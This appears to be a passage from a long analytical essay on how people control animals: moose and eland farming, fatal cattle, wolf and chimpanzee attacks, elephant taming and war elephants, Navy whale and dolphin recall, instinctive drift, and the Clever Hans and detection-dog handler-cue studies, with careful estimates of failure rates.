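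They worked for the reserve, and their account leaves out much of the cost. moose-farm.ru's *«The Conquest of the Nature» and so-called «Moose Farming»*, by a researcher from a second farm in Kostroma, objects that Knorre priced the meat without counting the milk and labour needed to bottle-feed every calf. The Kostroma farm opened in 1963 with plans for 800 moose but had no more than 20 in the 1970s. Its staff tried to make the moose graze as a herd, using shackles, whips, a rider on horseback and repeated drives through narrow gates. Young moose stayed together, but the adults dispersed to their own ranges whatever the herders did. The shackles also made it harder for the moose to feed, and their physical condition worsened.

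This is the clearest success for either Galton's or Diamond's list, since both held that herders need gregarious animals and moose are solitary. But the farm found another way to keep them. *Improvement of the elk domestication technology at Sumarokovsky State Nature Reserve* (Grachev, Bourdeiniy and colleagues, 2020) describes how a milkmaid takes away the newborn calf after three or four hours, then returns and lets the mother lick the traces of the birth from her hands. The cow accepts her in place of the calf and learns to recognise her voice and even her walk. During the milking season the cow ranges freely at night and returns by day.

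The method works on one cow at a time. According to moose-farm.ru, the cows feed almost entirely within 3,000 hectares but sometimes roam over 36,000, and the farm has to guard the whole area against poachers. Grachev and colleagues report that the herd numbers 40 to 50 in spring and 25 to 30 by winter, after the farm has sold young animals. Farmed moose meat costs far more than meat from hunting, so the farm relies partly on tourism, with more than 50,000 visitors in 2019. The farm now selects for tameness, though from a very small herd, by excluding calves from the milking herd if they attack visitors or run away from them.

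People can therefore manage moose, but not cheaply enough to farm them for meat. The cost depends partly on the species, because solitary animals take more labour to supervise. Several of the conditions on both lists are reasons why control would be expensive, which makes it harder to distinguish animals that could not be domesticated from those that were not worth domesticating.

The eland, a large African antelope, has fewer obvious faults. *Effects of routine handling in the husbandry of common eland* (Musa, 2024) dates the first attempt to domesticate it to 1892 and describes how keepers at Askania-Nova, a reserve in Ukraine, milked their animals. Almost a century later, *Helminths in an Askaniia-Nova herd of eland* (Treus and Dvoĭnoe, 1985) counted 60 animals there. A herd this small allows little selective breeding. If half were males, breeding from only the best 5% of them, as the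 fox researchers did, would leave one or two sires and quickly inbreed the herd.

*Habituation of common eland (Taurotragus oryx) to intensive routine handling* (Musa, Needham and colleagues, 2021) still described eland as undomesticated, naturally calm but quick to flee from anything new. King and colleagues attribute the lack of domestication to history. By the time people south of the Sahara had a way of life suited to domestication, cattle, sheep and goats were arriving from the north, so there was little reason to domesticate antelope.

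### Deaths caused by cattle, horses and dogs

Farmers have had thousands of years to breed dangerous cattle out of their herds. Residual risk is the danger that remains when keepers apply a method of control as intended. *Fatalities Caused by Cattle*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, provides an estimate for cattle. It found 21 deaths among people working with cattle in Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska from 2003 to 2008, excluding road collisions. Single bulls killed ten people, single cows killed six, and groups of cattle killed five.

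The investigators judged that the animal had struck the victim on purpose in 16 cases. In the other five, cattle crushed someone against a fixed object or knocked a gate into them. These judgements are rough because some attacks had no witnesses and many details came from newspapers. Even so, most of the victims seem to have died in attacks by one of the most thoroughly domesticated species.

The count is probably too low because it relied on press reports outside Iowa. Those reports missed five of the 15 deaths caused by cattle that a federal census recorded in the other three states from 2003 to 2007. If the press missed a third of deaths there over the whole study period, the true four-state total is about 27 or 28, or 4.6 a year. The four states had about 158,000 cattle operations, so roughly one in 34,000 had a death each year. At that rate, about one operation in 860 would have a death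 over a forty-year career.

Bulls cause far more than their share of deaths. If, for illustration, farms kept one bull for every 25 cows, ten deaths from bulls and six from cows would make each bull about 40 times as likely as each cow to kill someone. Cows are most dangerous around their young, and three of the six that killed had a calf with them. One victim was a woman removing a dead newborn calf from a pasture.

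Familiarity with people and the lack of a known history of aggression gave little protection. Farmers have more contact with dairy bulls than with beef bulls, but dairy bulls caused four of the deaths, and CDC describes them as especially possessive of their herd. A beef bull that killed a man in Iowa had been bottle-fed and raised by his family, who had noticed it becoming more aggressive. Seven of the 21 deaths involved animals with a known history of aggression. Farmers could have prevented those seven deaths, but not the other 14, by removing known aggressive animals in time.

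The keeper's condition matters too, since farmers may become less able to avoid a dangerous animal as they age. Two thirds of the victims were 60 or older, though CDC can't say whether this reflects greater risk or simply the age of farmers. It cites an earlier study of Iowa livestock farmers in which the odds of an animal-related injury were 5.4 times as high for those with a hearing aid and three times as high for those with arthritis or rheumatism.

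Dogs kill several dozen people a year in the United States, nearly all by biting. The country has more than 80 million dogs, so this is around one death per million dogs each year. Deaths involving horses are more often accidents, in which the horse throws or falls on its rider. A horse that likes people can still kill someone if a plastic bag frightens it. Breeding for friendliness does little to reduce this danger, which comes from the animal's size and speed.

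### Making animals less able to do harm

Farmers don't rely on temperament alone. They castrate and dehorn animals, and many avoid keeping a bull at all.

Castration stops a male from breeding and removes most of his testosterone, which usually makes him less aggressive. Farmers lose his offspring, and castrated cattle grow more slowly than bulls. The loss is small for draught work, and farmers have long ploughed with oxen, most of which are castrated males. Castration even made males more useful at the Soviet moose farm, where Yazan and Knorre found that the weight of intact bulls fell from 400–500 kg to 320–360 kg in the mating season, while castrated ones stayed fat and made the best workers.

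Castration has less effect on behaviour that doesn't depend on male hormones. Musa, Needham and colleagues put 29 young eland, 18 of them male, through a handling system ten times over four months. At the second and fourth sessions they vaccinated ten of the males against the hormone that triggers testosterone production and left the other eight untreated. The animals became calmer with repetition, but the vaccinated males were no calmer than the rest. Eland react to handling mainly out of fear, and lowering testosterone probably doesn't make them less afraid. In the same project, Musa did find that the vaccinated juveniles were less aggressive.

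Dehorning removes a weapon but doesn't reduce the animal's size or strength. It is painful unless the farmer uses anaesthetic and pain relief, and it leaves cattle on open range less able to defend themselves against predators. Breeding naturally hornless cattle avoids the operation but leaves farmers fewer animals to breed from. Dehorning would have prevented few of the deaths that the CDC studied. Twenty of the 21 victims died of blunt force to the head or chest, and the other died after a cow knocked him down and a syringe in his pocket injected him with antibiotic.

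Artificial insemination lets a farmer breed cows without a bull on the farm. One bull's semen can serve thousands of cows, so fewer people need to handle bulls, and those who do can have specialist training and strong pens. But the farmer has to notice when each cow is fertile, which a bull does unaided, and then restrain her while a skilled person inseminates her. This is easier with dairy cows, which come in for milking every day, than with beef cattle scattered over a large pasture. Removing the bulls from every farm in the CDC study would have prevented at most ten of the 21 deaths. The extra handling would also have added some risk, since seven people died while working with cattle in pens, chutes and other enclosed spaces.

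All these methods work best when the animal's dangerous feature is separate from the useful one. A cow gives as much milk without horns, and a steer doesn't need to breed to become beef. But an ox pulls a plough with the same weight and strength that can crush a farmer, so no operation can remove the danger and keep the usefulness.

The methods also rely on the keeper's planning and on greater force. A farmer castrates and dehorns calves while they are small enough to hold, because he knows how much they will weigh in two years. If he waits, he needs a squeeze chute, which is a narrow stall whose sides close on the animal. Getting cattle into one is dangerous. The youngest of the 21 victims, an eight-year-old boy, was helping to castrate cattle when an animal crushed him against the chute.

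## Taming by attachment and by force

A keeper who can't breed an animal for tameness can still tame it, which takes months or years instead of generations. The keeper can rear the animal from infancy so that it grows attached to people, or use force while it is still small enough to hold. Many keepers do both. Either way, the animal grows to its full adult strength.

### Attachment to people

Kolmården, a zoo in southern Sweden, let visitors into an enclosure to pet wolves that were used to people. In June 2012 the wolves killed a 30-year-old keeper who had gone in alone. The Local's *Expert slams zoo after new wolf attack details* (2012) reports that she had looked after them for three years, and that the head of the zoo called her actions standard procedure. Nobody saw the attack, and she may have been in the enclosure for up to an hour before colleagues noticed she was missing.

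The zoo had recorded aggression by its wolves before the attack that it said came without warning. The Local's *Wolves were aggressive prior to fatal attack* (2012) describes a 2011 incident report in which the wolves encircled a lone keeper. Screaming and sudden movements seemed to provoke them further, and a blow with a shovel had no effect. The keeper escaped. The zoo then told staff to be more careful and to note unusual behaviour, but made no major change to its procedures.

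Visitors had been hurt too. According to The Local's *Swedish teenage girl hurt in freak wolf attack* (2012), a wolf knocked over a television presenter in 2007, and a wolf bit a woman on the arm in 2010. A few weeks before the keeper's death, a wolf bit a 15-year-old girl in the thigh when she panicked. The wolves' behavior could change quickly. In a 1996 film described in The Local's *Watch the scary moment a Swedish wolf attacks keeper* (2016), a wolf let a visiting soldier cuddle it, then bit into his jacket and wouldn't let go.

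The keeper's three years with the wolves were therefore weak evidence that she was safe. If attacks come at a constant rate, three years without one rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year. The zoo as a whole had four known incidents in the roughly five years before her death, which is not far below that limit. Each incident had its own explanation, such as the girl's panic, which may have made it easier to overlook how often they happened.

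In 2016 a district court convicted the zoo's former head of manslaughter. The Local's *Former Swedish zoo head convicted over fatal wolf attack* (2016) reports that the keeper had been alone with eight adult wolves and had no alarm or radio, and that the wolf guides had no written instructions for difficult situations. The defence argued that nobody could have predicted the attack.

Wild wolves very rarely attack people, partly because they usually keep away. The International Wolf Center's *The risks associated with a wolf attacking a human are ‘above zero’* calls the risk of an attack "far too low to calculate". The Center notes that before a fatal attack in Canada in 2005, wolves that showed no fear of humans had been visiting an open rubbish dump near the victim's camp. Taming deliberately removes this fear, so a keeper among tame wolves depends entirely on their tolerance.

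Big cats raised by people have similar histories. In 2003 a seven-year-old tiger that had performed with the illusionist Roy Horn for years seized him by the neck during a show in Las Vegas and left him partly paralysed. Horn maintained that the tiger was trying to drag him to safety after he fell ill on stage, but one of the show's animal handlers blamed a mistake by Horn. Even if Horn was right, the tiger's attachment didn't make it safe, because it maimed him while trying to help.

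The chimpanzee Travis had a much cleaner record than the Kolmården wolves. He was Sandra Herold's pet for 14 years in Stamford, Connecticut. The prosecutor's account, *Statement of David I. Cohen*, mentions only one earlier incident involving the police, in 2003, when Travis got out of a car and evaded capture for a while. In February 2009 he let himself out of the house. Herold got him back inside and gave him tea containing an anti-anxiety drug. Charla Nash, whom he had met many times, drove over to help, and he attacked her as she got out of her car. Herold tried to stop him with a shovel and then a butcher's knife, and a police officer later shot him. The post-mortem found no disease that could explain the attack, and nobody could say whether the drug had contributed.

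Fourteen years without an attack rules out only rates higher than about one attack every five years. Even that estimate is too optimistic, because Travis spent much of that time growing up. If only his last four years are good evidence of how he behaved as an adult, the record can't rule out a rate of one attack every 16 months.

Four months before the attack, a state biologist warned in a memo that Travis was fully mature and "tremendously strong", and could seriously hurt someone who entered his territory (Lawrence Journal-World, *Biologist voiced concerns about chimp*). The biologist reasoned from the nature of adult chimpanzees, which turned out to be a better guide than Travis's own history. One correct warning is weak evidence, though, because nobody counts the warnings about pets that never hurt anyone. The state agency never passed its concerns on to Herold, and Cohen brought no charges,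 partly because Travis's clean record gave Herold no reason to expect an attack.

Herold and the Kolmården keeper of 2011 each resorted to hitting the animal with a shovel, which didn't work. Attachment makes an animal less inclined to attack, but gives the keeper no way to stop an attack. Tamers who use force try to teach a young animal that resistance doesn't work.

### Taming elephant calves in Myanmar

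The Myanma Timber Enterprise leaves elephant calves with their mothers, with little handling, until they are about four. *Asian elephant calf physiology and mahout perspectives during taming in Myanmar* (Crawley, Nandar and colleagues, 2024) followed 41 calves through the taming that comes next. The calves averaged 1.7 metres at the shoulder.

On the first day, the staff lightly sedate the calf, and a mahout leads its mother away. The mahouts tie ropes to the calf's legs and shoulders and put a band around its chest, then gradually remove these over the next week to ten days. About five times a day, a group of mahouts surrounds the calf for 45 minutes, rubbing it all over and singing to it. The calf also practises carrying a rider on daily walks. As it gets used to people, the mahouts teach it to follow commands, such as to raise a foreleg or turn left. The intensive stage lasts a month.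 Tamers across Asia generally combine rewards, punishment, and pressure that stops when the calf does what they want.

Trained adult elephants, known as kumkis or kunkis, help the mahouts. Each camp has about as many kumkis as calves. The kumkis control the calves and accompany them on walks, so the mahouts need less direct contact with the calves. In India, forest departments also use kumkis to capture wild elephants or drive them away from farms. A kumki provides the strength that people lack, but a mahout still has to control it, which he can do because other mahouts tamed it when it was young, often with the help of older kumkis. As long as the kumkis obey, nobody in the camp has to overpower a resisting adult elephant.

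Taming is hard on the calves. The stress hormone cortisol was highest in their blood on the first day and had fallen by a median of 67% nine days later. Over the same nine days, an enzyme released by damaged muscle rose about sevenfold in the calves, probably because they strained against the ropes, but by only 35% in the kumkis. A ratio of white blood cells that may indicate longer-lasting stress rose sharply in the calves and took up to two months to settle. It rose just as sharply at first in the seven kumkis with enough samples, so taming may also stress the adults, or something else in the camps, such as heat, may have contributed.

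Some of these changes are no larger than those in livestock during transport. Crawley and colleagues cite a study in which the muscle enzyme rose ninefold in cattle after 24 hours on the road. But earlier work on the same elephants found that calf mortality rose by more than 50% around the age of taming, although it has since declined.

Many of the mahouts disliked what they were doing. Asked how they felt about seeing a calf in the chest band, 63% said they pitied it but thought the band was necessary, and another 21% said they felt sad. Only 26% thought they could tame a calf with reward and no punishment, while 60% thought they couldn't and 12% said sometimes. Those who said no mainly cited danger to the mahout, usually of being crushed during the taming. Some also feared they could never trust the elephant afterwards.

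An earlier survey had different results. Crawley, Lahdenperä and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating changes within the handling system of the largest semi-captive population*, found that 54% of handlers thought taming by reward alone was possible and 34% did not. More experienced handlers were more likely to think it would work. The later survey interviewed men involved in taming, who may have been more conscious of the danger of being crushed. In both surveys the mahouts were mostly judging a method they had not tried, so neither shows whether it would work.

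### Dominance and the ankus

Elephant handlers in Asia and in Western zoos have traditionally carried an ankus, a staff with a metal hook and point for pulling or prodding the elephant's skin. According to *The Changing Face of Elephant Management in the United States* (Priest, 1994), keepers who worked in the same space as the elephant with no barrier ("free contact") used rewards and the ankus to become the dominant member of its social hierarchy. When mahouts in Myanmar were asked what the singing and rubbing during taming were for, 29% said they helped to "dominate" the calf, and 52% said they made it "clever", by which they generally meant obedient.

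The ankus may work simply because an elephant learns that the hook hurts and that moving away ends the pain, without seeing the handler as a higher-ranking elephant. Priest's account of the San Diego Wild Animal Park offers some support. When keepers there started offering elephants food for touching a foam target, cows that had been trained to move away from the hook were wary at first. They needed a few hours of training, spread over three weeks, to learn to approach the target.

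The two explanations predict that an elephant will disobey under different conditions. If it accepts its handler's rank, it should obey even without the hook, until it sees a chance to challenge that rank. If it has only learned to avoid pain, it should obey as long as it thinks the handler can hurt it. Neither explanation implies that it will obey a stranger.

Force seems to produce more reliable obedience than reward alone. Crawley and colleagues (2024) cite a study of zoo elephants handled either in free contact, where keepers used pressure as well as rewards, or in protected contact, where keepers stayed behind a barrier and used only rewards. The elephants in free contact refused fewer commands and responded faster. Because the two groups differed in both the barrier and the training, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the force.

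Keepers at San Diego argued that their work required free contact with the elephants. The Los Angeles Times' *Taming Tamers* (1992) reports that they said they needed to reach elephants too sick to come to a gate, spot injuries early, and protect a newborn calf from its startled mother. They also believed the herd needed a person as its dominant member, to act as referee. The park's managers replied that they would rather lose a calf than risk a keeper's life by intervening.

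### Changing mahouts

The traditional mahout learned the work young and stayed with one elephant for years or decades. In the 2019 survey by Crawley and colleagues, the typical mahout in Myanmar was 22 years old, had three years' experience, and had been with his current elephant for 12 months. New mahouts are supposed to serve a two-year apprenticeship, but only 17% had served any, and those apprenticeships lasted two months on average. The researchers separately interviewed 23 long-serving staff. Most said that mahouts used to be older and more experienced, and most also thought that people used to treat elephants worse.

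Elephants don't readily transfer their obedience from one mahout to another. The mahouts reported that 44% of their elephants responded only to their own mahout, while 21% responded to anyone. Crawley, Liehrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Influence of handler relationships and experience on health parameters*, tested this by having a mahout stand at the far end of a marked strip less than eight metres long and call an elephant to cross it. Elephants crossed 79% of the time for their own mahout and 51% for another elephant's mahout. The gap was wider among older elephants. Their model predicted that a 37-year-old female would come to her own mahout more than 99% of the time but to another only 56%.

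Elephants also responded faster to familiar mahouts. Among those that completed the task, the model's predicted response time for a female was 2.6 seconds with a mahout she had known for seven and a half years and 4.4 seconds with a stranger. Crossing a strip of ground is a minor demand on an elephant, so the test is better evidence about everyday cooperation than about whether a frightened or angry elephant would stop on command.

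Mahouts may also use more force when they are new to an elephant. Adult elephants that had been with their mahout longer had lower levels of the muscle-damage enzyme. Crawley and colleagues suggest that new mahouts rely more on physical persuasion until the pair understand each other. But stress hormones showed no such pattern, and changes in workload might explain the enzyme result. Research they cite suggests that a mahout needs about three years to understand an elephant and five to build trust, while a typical pairing in Myanmar is only a year old.

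### Musth and adult strength

Unlike a change of handler, musth is unavoidable. It is a periodic state in which a bull elephant's testosterone rises sharply and he becomes more aggressive. Control that depends on the handler's rank is particularly unreliable during musth, because a wild bull in musth often dominates larger bulls that are not. Mahouts commonly chain a bull until musth passes, in effect controlling only where he is and no longer how he behaves. At San Diego, keepers had not worked the adult bulls in free contact for several years because of the danger.

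Many captive elephants evidently become manageable again after attacking people, which counts against a literal reading of the common saying that a tamed elephant obeys only until it discovers its own strength. Crawley and colleagues cite interviews with 200 mahouts in India, 92% of whom had been attacked at least once by their elephants. Kumar, Pradheeps and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Invasive Assessment of Physiological Stress in Captive Asian Elephants*, cite a report that about 55% of India's captive elephants had been involved in injuring or killing people. However, interviews with mahouts necessarily leave out those who died, and some of the elephants may have spent much of their time in chains after an attack.

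These figures suggest that control by force tends to lapse and then recover. This control is therefore hard to judge from an elephant's present behaviour. A handler may see months of obedience after an attack and conclude that he has restored his authority, when the elephant is simply no longer in musth, in pain or frightened.

### How often elephants kill their handlers

Estimates of mahout deaths at the Myanma Timber Enterprise range from 10 to 20 a year. One expert put a Burmese mahout's lifetime chance of being killed by an elephant at one in five, which is roughly what a yearly risk of 1 in 200 would produce over a 40-year career. At the same yearly risk, a mahout who left after five years would face a chance of about 1 in 40. But shorter careers may make each year more dangerous, because fewer mahouts would be experienced.

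Kumar and colleagues report that captive elephants killed 274 people in the Indian state of Kerala between 1989 and 2003. They give an average of 10 deaths a year, but their total implies about 18. They attribute the deaths mainly to physical abuse, stress and mismanagement, so using force to control the elephants may have caused some of the attacks.

Priest reports that elephants killed 17 keepers in the United States from 1976 to 1994, eight of them in the last five years. He took this as a sign that the risk was rising. If the risk had been constant, there would still have been about a 7% chance of eight or more of the 17 deaths falling in the last five years, so the evidence for a rise is suggestive but weak. He also writes that elephant keeping ranked just below coal mining in official statistics on the country's most dangerous occupations, while other accounts place it above. The order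 depends heavily on the number of keepers. With 17 deaths in 18 years, a keeper's annual risk of being killed was about 1 in 320 if there were 300 keepers, and half that if there were 600.

American zoos were probably no safer than Myanmar's logging camps relative to the amount of contact involved. The United States had about one death a year, and members of the American zoo association had 307 elephants in 1994, so the rate was about one death a year for every 300 zoo elephants. Myanmar, with about 3,000 elephants, had one a year for every 150 to 300. But mahouts work with their elephants for five to eight hours a day, probably much longer than a zoo keeper spends beside any one animal. The comparison is rough because some of the American victims may have worked in circuses, whose elephants are not included in the 307.

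Dominance can't prevent every death. In 1991 an elephant in San Diego killed the keeper Pam Orsi. Priest says a female elephant stepped on her by accident, while the Los Angeles Times reported that she was caught between two fighting elephants. Neither account suggests that an elephant had challenged her authority.

### War elephants

On a battlefield, the enemy tries to break the driver's control of the elephant. *War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) uses these animals as a model for human oversight of AI weapons, and collects several failures from a modern history of war elephants. In one, the Macedonian king Antigonus Gonatas was besieging the Greek city of Megara in 266 BC when the defenders covered pigs in tar, set them alight and drove them at his elephants, which panicked and fled. Gonatas then had pigs kept among his elephants so that the elephants would get used to them.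 The story survives in Polyaenus and Aelian, who wrote more than four centuries later, so the details are uncertain.

Feldman and colleagues also describe elephants at Alexander's battle with Darius in 331 BC that lost their drivers, had no room to manoeuvre and lashed out at their own side. This seems to be a mix-up with the battle of the Hydaspes in 326 BC, where Alexander fought the Indian king Porus. The Greek historian Arrian describes such a scene there, but nothing comparable in his account of the earlier battle.

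Plutarch describes a battle between Rome and Carthage in which a Roman officer struck the leading elephant with the spike of a standard. It turned and ran into the one behind, throwing the whole attack into confusion. He adds that dead and wounded elephants caused the greatest slaughter among the Carthaginians. In Hannibal's last battle, according to Appian's *Punic Wars*, horsemen wounded the elephants on both wings with darts until they became unmanageable. Their drivers still got them out of the fighting, so a driver who could no longer make an elephant attack might still be able to lead it away.

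The Carthaginian general Hasdrubal equipped his elephant drivers to kill their own animals if they lost control of them. *Flaubert's elephants* (2007) quotes the Roman historian Livy, who says that each driver carried a chisel and a mallet. When an elephant ran wild among its own troops, the driver hammered the chisel in where the head joins the neck. In the battle Livy describes, drivers killed more elephants than the enemy did. Livy wrote about two centuries later and from the Roman side, but he presents the tools as a standard precaution, which suggests that commanders expected to lose control of some animals in any serious fight.

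Hasdrubal's drivers had more force than their elephants only in the narrow sense that they could kill them, since they couldn't make them obey. Mahouts plan ahead and use force while an elephant is still a calf that ropes, a group of people and kumkis (trained elephants) can hold, much as farmers plan ahead when they dehorn cattle. Keepers who rely on attachment also plan ahead, by taking charge of an animal's food and company while it is young. Once the animal is grown, both kinds of keeper depend mostly on what it learned before it was strong enough to refuse.

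## Training with rewards

A trainer can teach an animal with rewards even after it has grown too strong to force. A whale, for example, will work for fish from a person it could easily kill. The trainer needs only something the animal wants and a way to give it at the right moment.

### Reinforcement and punishment

Operant conditioning changes how often a behaviour occurs by controlling what follows it. Reinforcement is any consequence that makes the behaviour more frequent, and punishment is any consequence that makes it less frequent. Trainers call a consequence "positive" if they add something and "negative" if they take something away, so negative reinforcement isn't punishment.

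| Term | What follows the behaviour | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive reinforcement | Something pleasant starts | A dolphin touches a ball and gets a fish |
| Negative reinforcement | Something unpleasant stops | An elephant lifts its leg and the handler takes the hook away |
| Positive punishment | Something unpleasant starts | A whale rubs against a boat and gets a mild electric shock |
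| Negative punishment | Something pleasant stops | An elephant makes a mistake and its trainer walks off with the food |

A 2008 review by the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA) gives the two elephant examples. Most marine mammal trainers rely on positive reinforcement. The U.S. Navy's *Training* page describes rewarding correct responses and ignoring incorrect ones.

The timing of a reward matters a great deal. If a dolphin touches a ball and gets a fish five seconds later, the fish may reinforce whatever the dolphin is doing by then. Trainers solve this with a bridge, a signal such as a whistle or click that they pair with food until the animal learns that food will follow. They can then sound the whistle as the dolphin touches the ball and deliver the fish afterwards.

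A target is an object the animal learns to touch, so the trainer can move the animal by moving the object. Zookeepers use targets to position elephants while working from behind a barrier. Shaping means rewarding small steps toward the final behaviour, starting with something the animal already does. Generalisation means that what the animal has learned carries over to new places, people and equipment.

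### Teaching a whale to come when called

In 1969 the US Navy began training whales in Hawaii to find lost torpedoes on the seabed. The staff taught a pilot whale named Morgan to come when called, which he had to do reliably before they could let him out to sea (Bowers and Henderson, *Project Deep Ops*, 1972).

The trainers put an underwater buzzer in Morgan's pen and rewarded him for bumping it with his head, so the buzzer was both signal and target. After 28 training days, he would come to it from anywhere in the pen. Whales tend to bump a target and swim on, so the trainers next made him hold his head against the buzzer until a whistle sounded. To teach him to swim through a gate, they moved the buzzer a little further through the opening on each trial.

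Morgan then learned to follow a boat, first around his pen, then in a larger enclosure, then in the bay, and finally in the open ocean. The trainers also made the whales' rewards less frequent, from one fish for every 30 seconds of following the boat to one every 3 to 20 minutes at sea.

The trainers built up the recovery task in the same way, then linked the steps into a chain. The whale took a mouthpiece carrying a pair of grabber arms, dived to a target that gave off a sound, pressed the arms against it until they came off, and brought the mouthpiece back. The trainers generally rewarded the whale only after it completed the whole chain. Morgan eventually did this at 1,654 feet (about 500 metres), where no trainer could see him or step in.

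The whales found it harder to generalise what they had learned. A killer whale called Ishmael had learned to use gates in California but needed basic retraining in Hawaii. Whales that had practised with targets in fixed positions learned the route and had trouble when the trainers moved the target. A change in the rubber on the mouthpiece could make the killer whales refuse to carry it, and retraining sometimes took six to eight hours.

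Dogs trained to detect a pure chemical can similarly fail to recognize it in a mixture. *Canine Olfaction*, a review, cites an experiment with dogs trained on pure potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some explosives. When researchers offered four mixtures containing it, 87% of the dogs missed at least one. If every dog was equally likely to miss each mixture, and the misses were independent, a dog would miss any given mixture about 40% of the time. The trainers wanted the dogs to find explosives, but had taught them to find the pure chemical.

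### Animals that are free to leave

The U.S. Navy still trains dolphins and sea lions to find and mark objects at sea, according to NIWC Pacific's *Marine Mammal Program*. A Navy page archived in 2004 states that staff release the animals untethered into the open ocean almost daily, and that "only a few" have failed to return since the programme began.

The Navy gives no exact rate, but the whale researcher Kenneth Balcomb (1995), in *Cetacean Releases*, lists five dolphins that it "inadvertently released" between 1985 and 1992. Suppose, for illustration, that the Navy released 50 dolphins on 200 days of each of those eight years. That would be 80,000 releases, with one loss per 16,000. Each dolphin would then have a 1 in 80 chance of being lost each year, or about one in five over a 20-year career. So even a very reliable recall can fail at some point in many animals' lives.

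Some of these dolphins seem to have left by choice. One of the five, Scanner, left with a group of wild dolphins in April 1992 and came back, but disappeared for good nine days later. The best-known story of this kind is probably false. In 2013 Russian state media reported that three Ukrainian military dolphins had left, perhaps in search of mates, but Ukrainian officials called the story "absolutely fabricated", according to ABC News' *'Killer' Military Dolphins Go AWOL for Love?* (2013).

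The whales in Hawaii were much less reliable than the Navy's dolphins appear to be. Of the three that worked in the open ocean, only Morgan stayed under control without a major lapse. Ishmael disappeared in February 1971, after about five months of regular sea training. The plan of five trips a week would have given him about 110 trips, but bad weather cancelled many of them. On his last trip he dived to 500 feet, then made two shallow dives and spat out the grabber. He started back toward the recall buzzer but turned away, and a search by boat and helicopter never found him.

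Four months later another killer whale, Ahab, left the boat on the way home. For more than 14 hours he answered the recall "only if the crew's plans followed his". The crew got him back after 24 hours and more than 50 nautical miles, using a radio transmitter on his back. Ishmael's transmitter had been faulty, and the staff were convinced that they could have recovered him with a working one. Bowers and Henderson ended Ahab's dive training partly because they couldn't build a longer-range transmitter in time.

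An animal may also come back because it can't feed itself. When scientists released nine dolphins off Perth in 1992 after 11 years in captivity, one male returned after 11 days and followed a boat into his old enclosure. According to Balcomb, the dolphin had lost 10.8% of his weight. But a dolphin that escaped in the Bahamas after at least 17 years in captivity was alive among wild dolphins up to eight months later, so not every captive animal comes to depend on its keeper for food.

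Falconers depend on hunger more openly. They feed a hawk or falcon slightly less than it would choose to eat, so that it is hungry enough to fly back to the glove for meat but strong enough to hunt. They weigh it regularly, because a bird that is too heavy may ignore the glove and one that is too light may weaken or die. The bird learns to return over longer and longer distances on a line before the falconer flies it free.

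Even so, falconers lose many birds. *Conservation Values from Falconry* (Kenward 2009) reports that before 1970 British falconers lost or released most of their birds within the first year. They kept goshawks longer, perhaps because these were expensive imports, but eventually lost or released 52% of them. These figures overstate the losses because they include birds that falconers released on purpose.

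More recent Spanish figures cover escapes but not the total number of flights, so they can't show how often a bird fails to return. According to *Assessing the introduction of exotic raptors into the wild from falconry* (2021), falconers reported 1,995 escaped birds on one website from 2006 to 2018 and never recovered 64.3% of them. The main cause of escape was faulty equipment, which suggests that straps and transmitters, as well as hunger, had kept many of the birds from leaving. Falconers have long tied bells to their birds to help find them, and many now use radio tags.

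### Instinctive drift

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, ran a business that trained animals for shows, shops and television. By 1961 they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a recurring kind of failure, often after the training seemed to have succeeded.

In one display, a pig had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. Pigs learned this quickly and at first did it eagerly. But over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with its snout and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig might take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, which was too slow to earn enough food in a day. A raccoon with a similar task rubbed its coins together and wouldn't let go of them,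 and it did this more and more even though the rubbing earned no reward.

The Brelands called this instinctive drift because the animals drifted from what they had learned toward their species' natural behaviour. Pigs root for food, and raccoons rub and wash theirs. The drift made the animals work harder and wait longer to eat, so it wasn't a way of getting more reward for less effort.

The Brelands found that making an animal hungrier made the problem worse. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) compare the Brelands' cases to Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal starts to respond to a signal for food much as it responds to the food. The coin regularly comes before food, so the pig begins to treat the coin as something to root up. On this account, the reward itself causes the drift, and a hungrier pig would root more.

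The Brelands' paper is good evidence that drift happens but poor evidence of how often. They picked their examples from many failures and seldom say how many animals succeeded. In one case, about 20% of chickens that had to peck toy capsules off a slide started dragging them into the cage and pounding them on the floor, so most managed the task. None of the examples involved an attack, although predators naturally get food by hunting.

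The Brelands mostly handled these problems by changing the exhibit rather than the animal's behavior. Over half the chickens that had to stand still on a platform scratched at it instead, so the Brelands turned the exhibit into a "dancing chicken". Chickens trained to play a miniature baseball game chased the ball wildly when the trainers removed the cage for photographs, so the trainers put the cage back.

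### Answering the handler

Reward can also teach an animal to watch its handler instead of doing the task. In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, taught his horse, Hans, to answer questions by tapping a hoof, and rewarded right answers with food. Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic and read numbers. He could answer strangers when von Osten was away, and a commission that investigated in 1904 found no trickery.

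The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who published his study in 1907, varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When he showed Hans numbered cards, the horse tapped correctly 98% of the time if the questioner had seen the card and 8% if not. Hans also did badly when he couldn't see the questioner. He started tapping when people leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and stopped when they raised their heads a little as the count reached the right number. Pfungst could make him tap any number by moving his own head.

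Von Osten had rewarded his horse Hans for stopping at the right number, and the best cue the horse could find for when to stop was the questioner's head rising. As long as the questioner knew the answer, following this cue gave the same results as doing arithmetic. More tests with questioners who knew the answer would have made people more confident in Hans without showing whether he could do arithmetic.

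The same problem has more serious consequences with detection dogs, because a dog's alert can lead police to search someone. Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested 18 dogs and their handlers in a church that contained no drugs or explosives. The handlers believed that target scents were hidden there and that red paper marked the location in some rooms. Some rooms also had hidden sausages and tennis balls to attract the dogs. Each team searched four rooms twice, making 144 searches in total.

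The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them false. Only 21 searches, or 15%, correctly ended with no alert. In rooms with red paper, alerts clustered around the paper, which drew more of them than the sausages and balls did. A dog has no reason to care about red paper, so the handlers' beliefs must have influenced the results.

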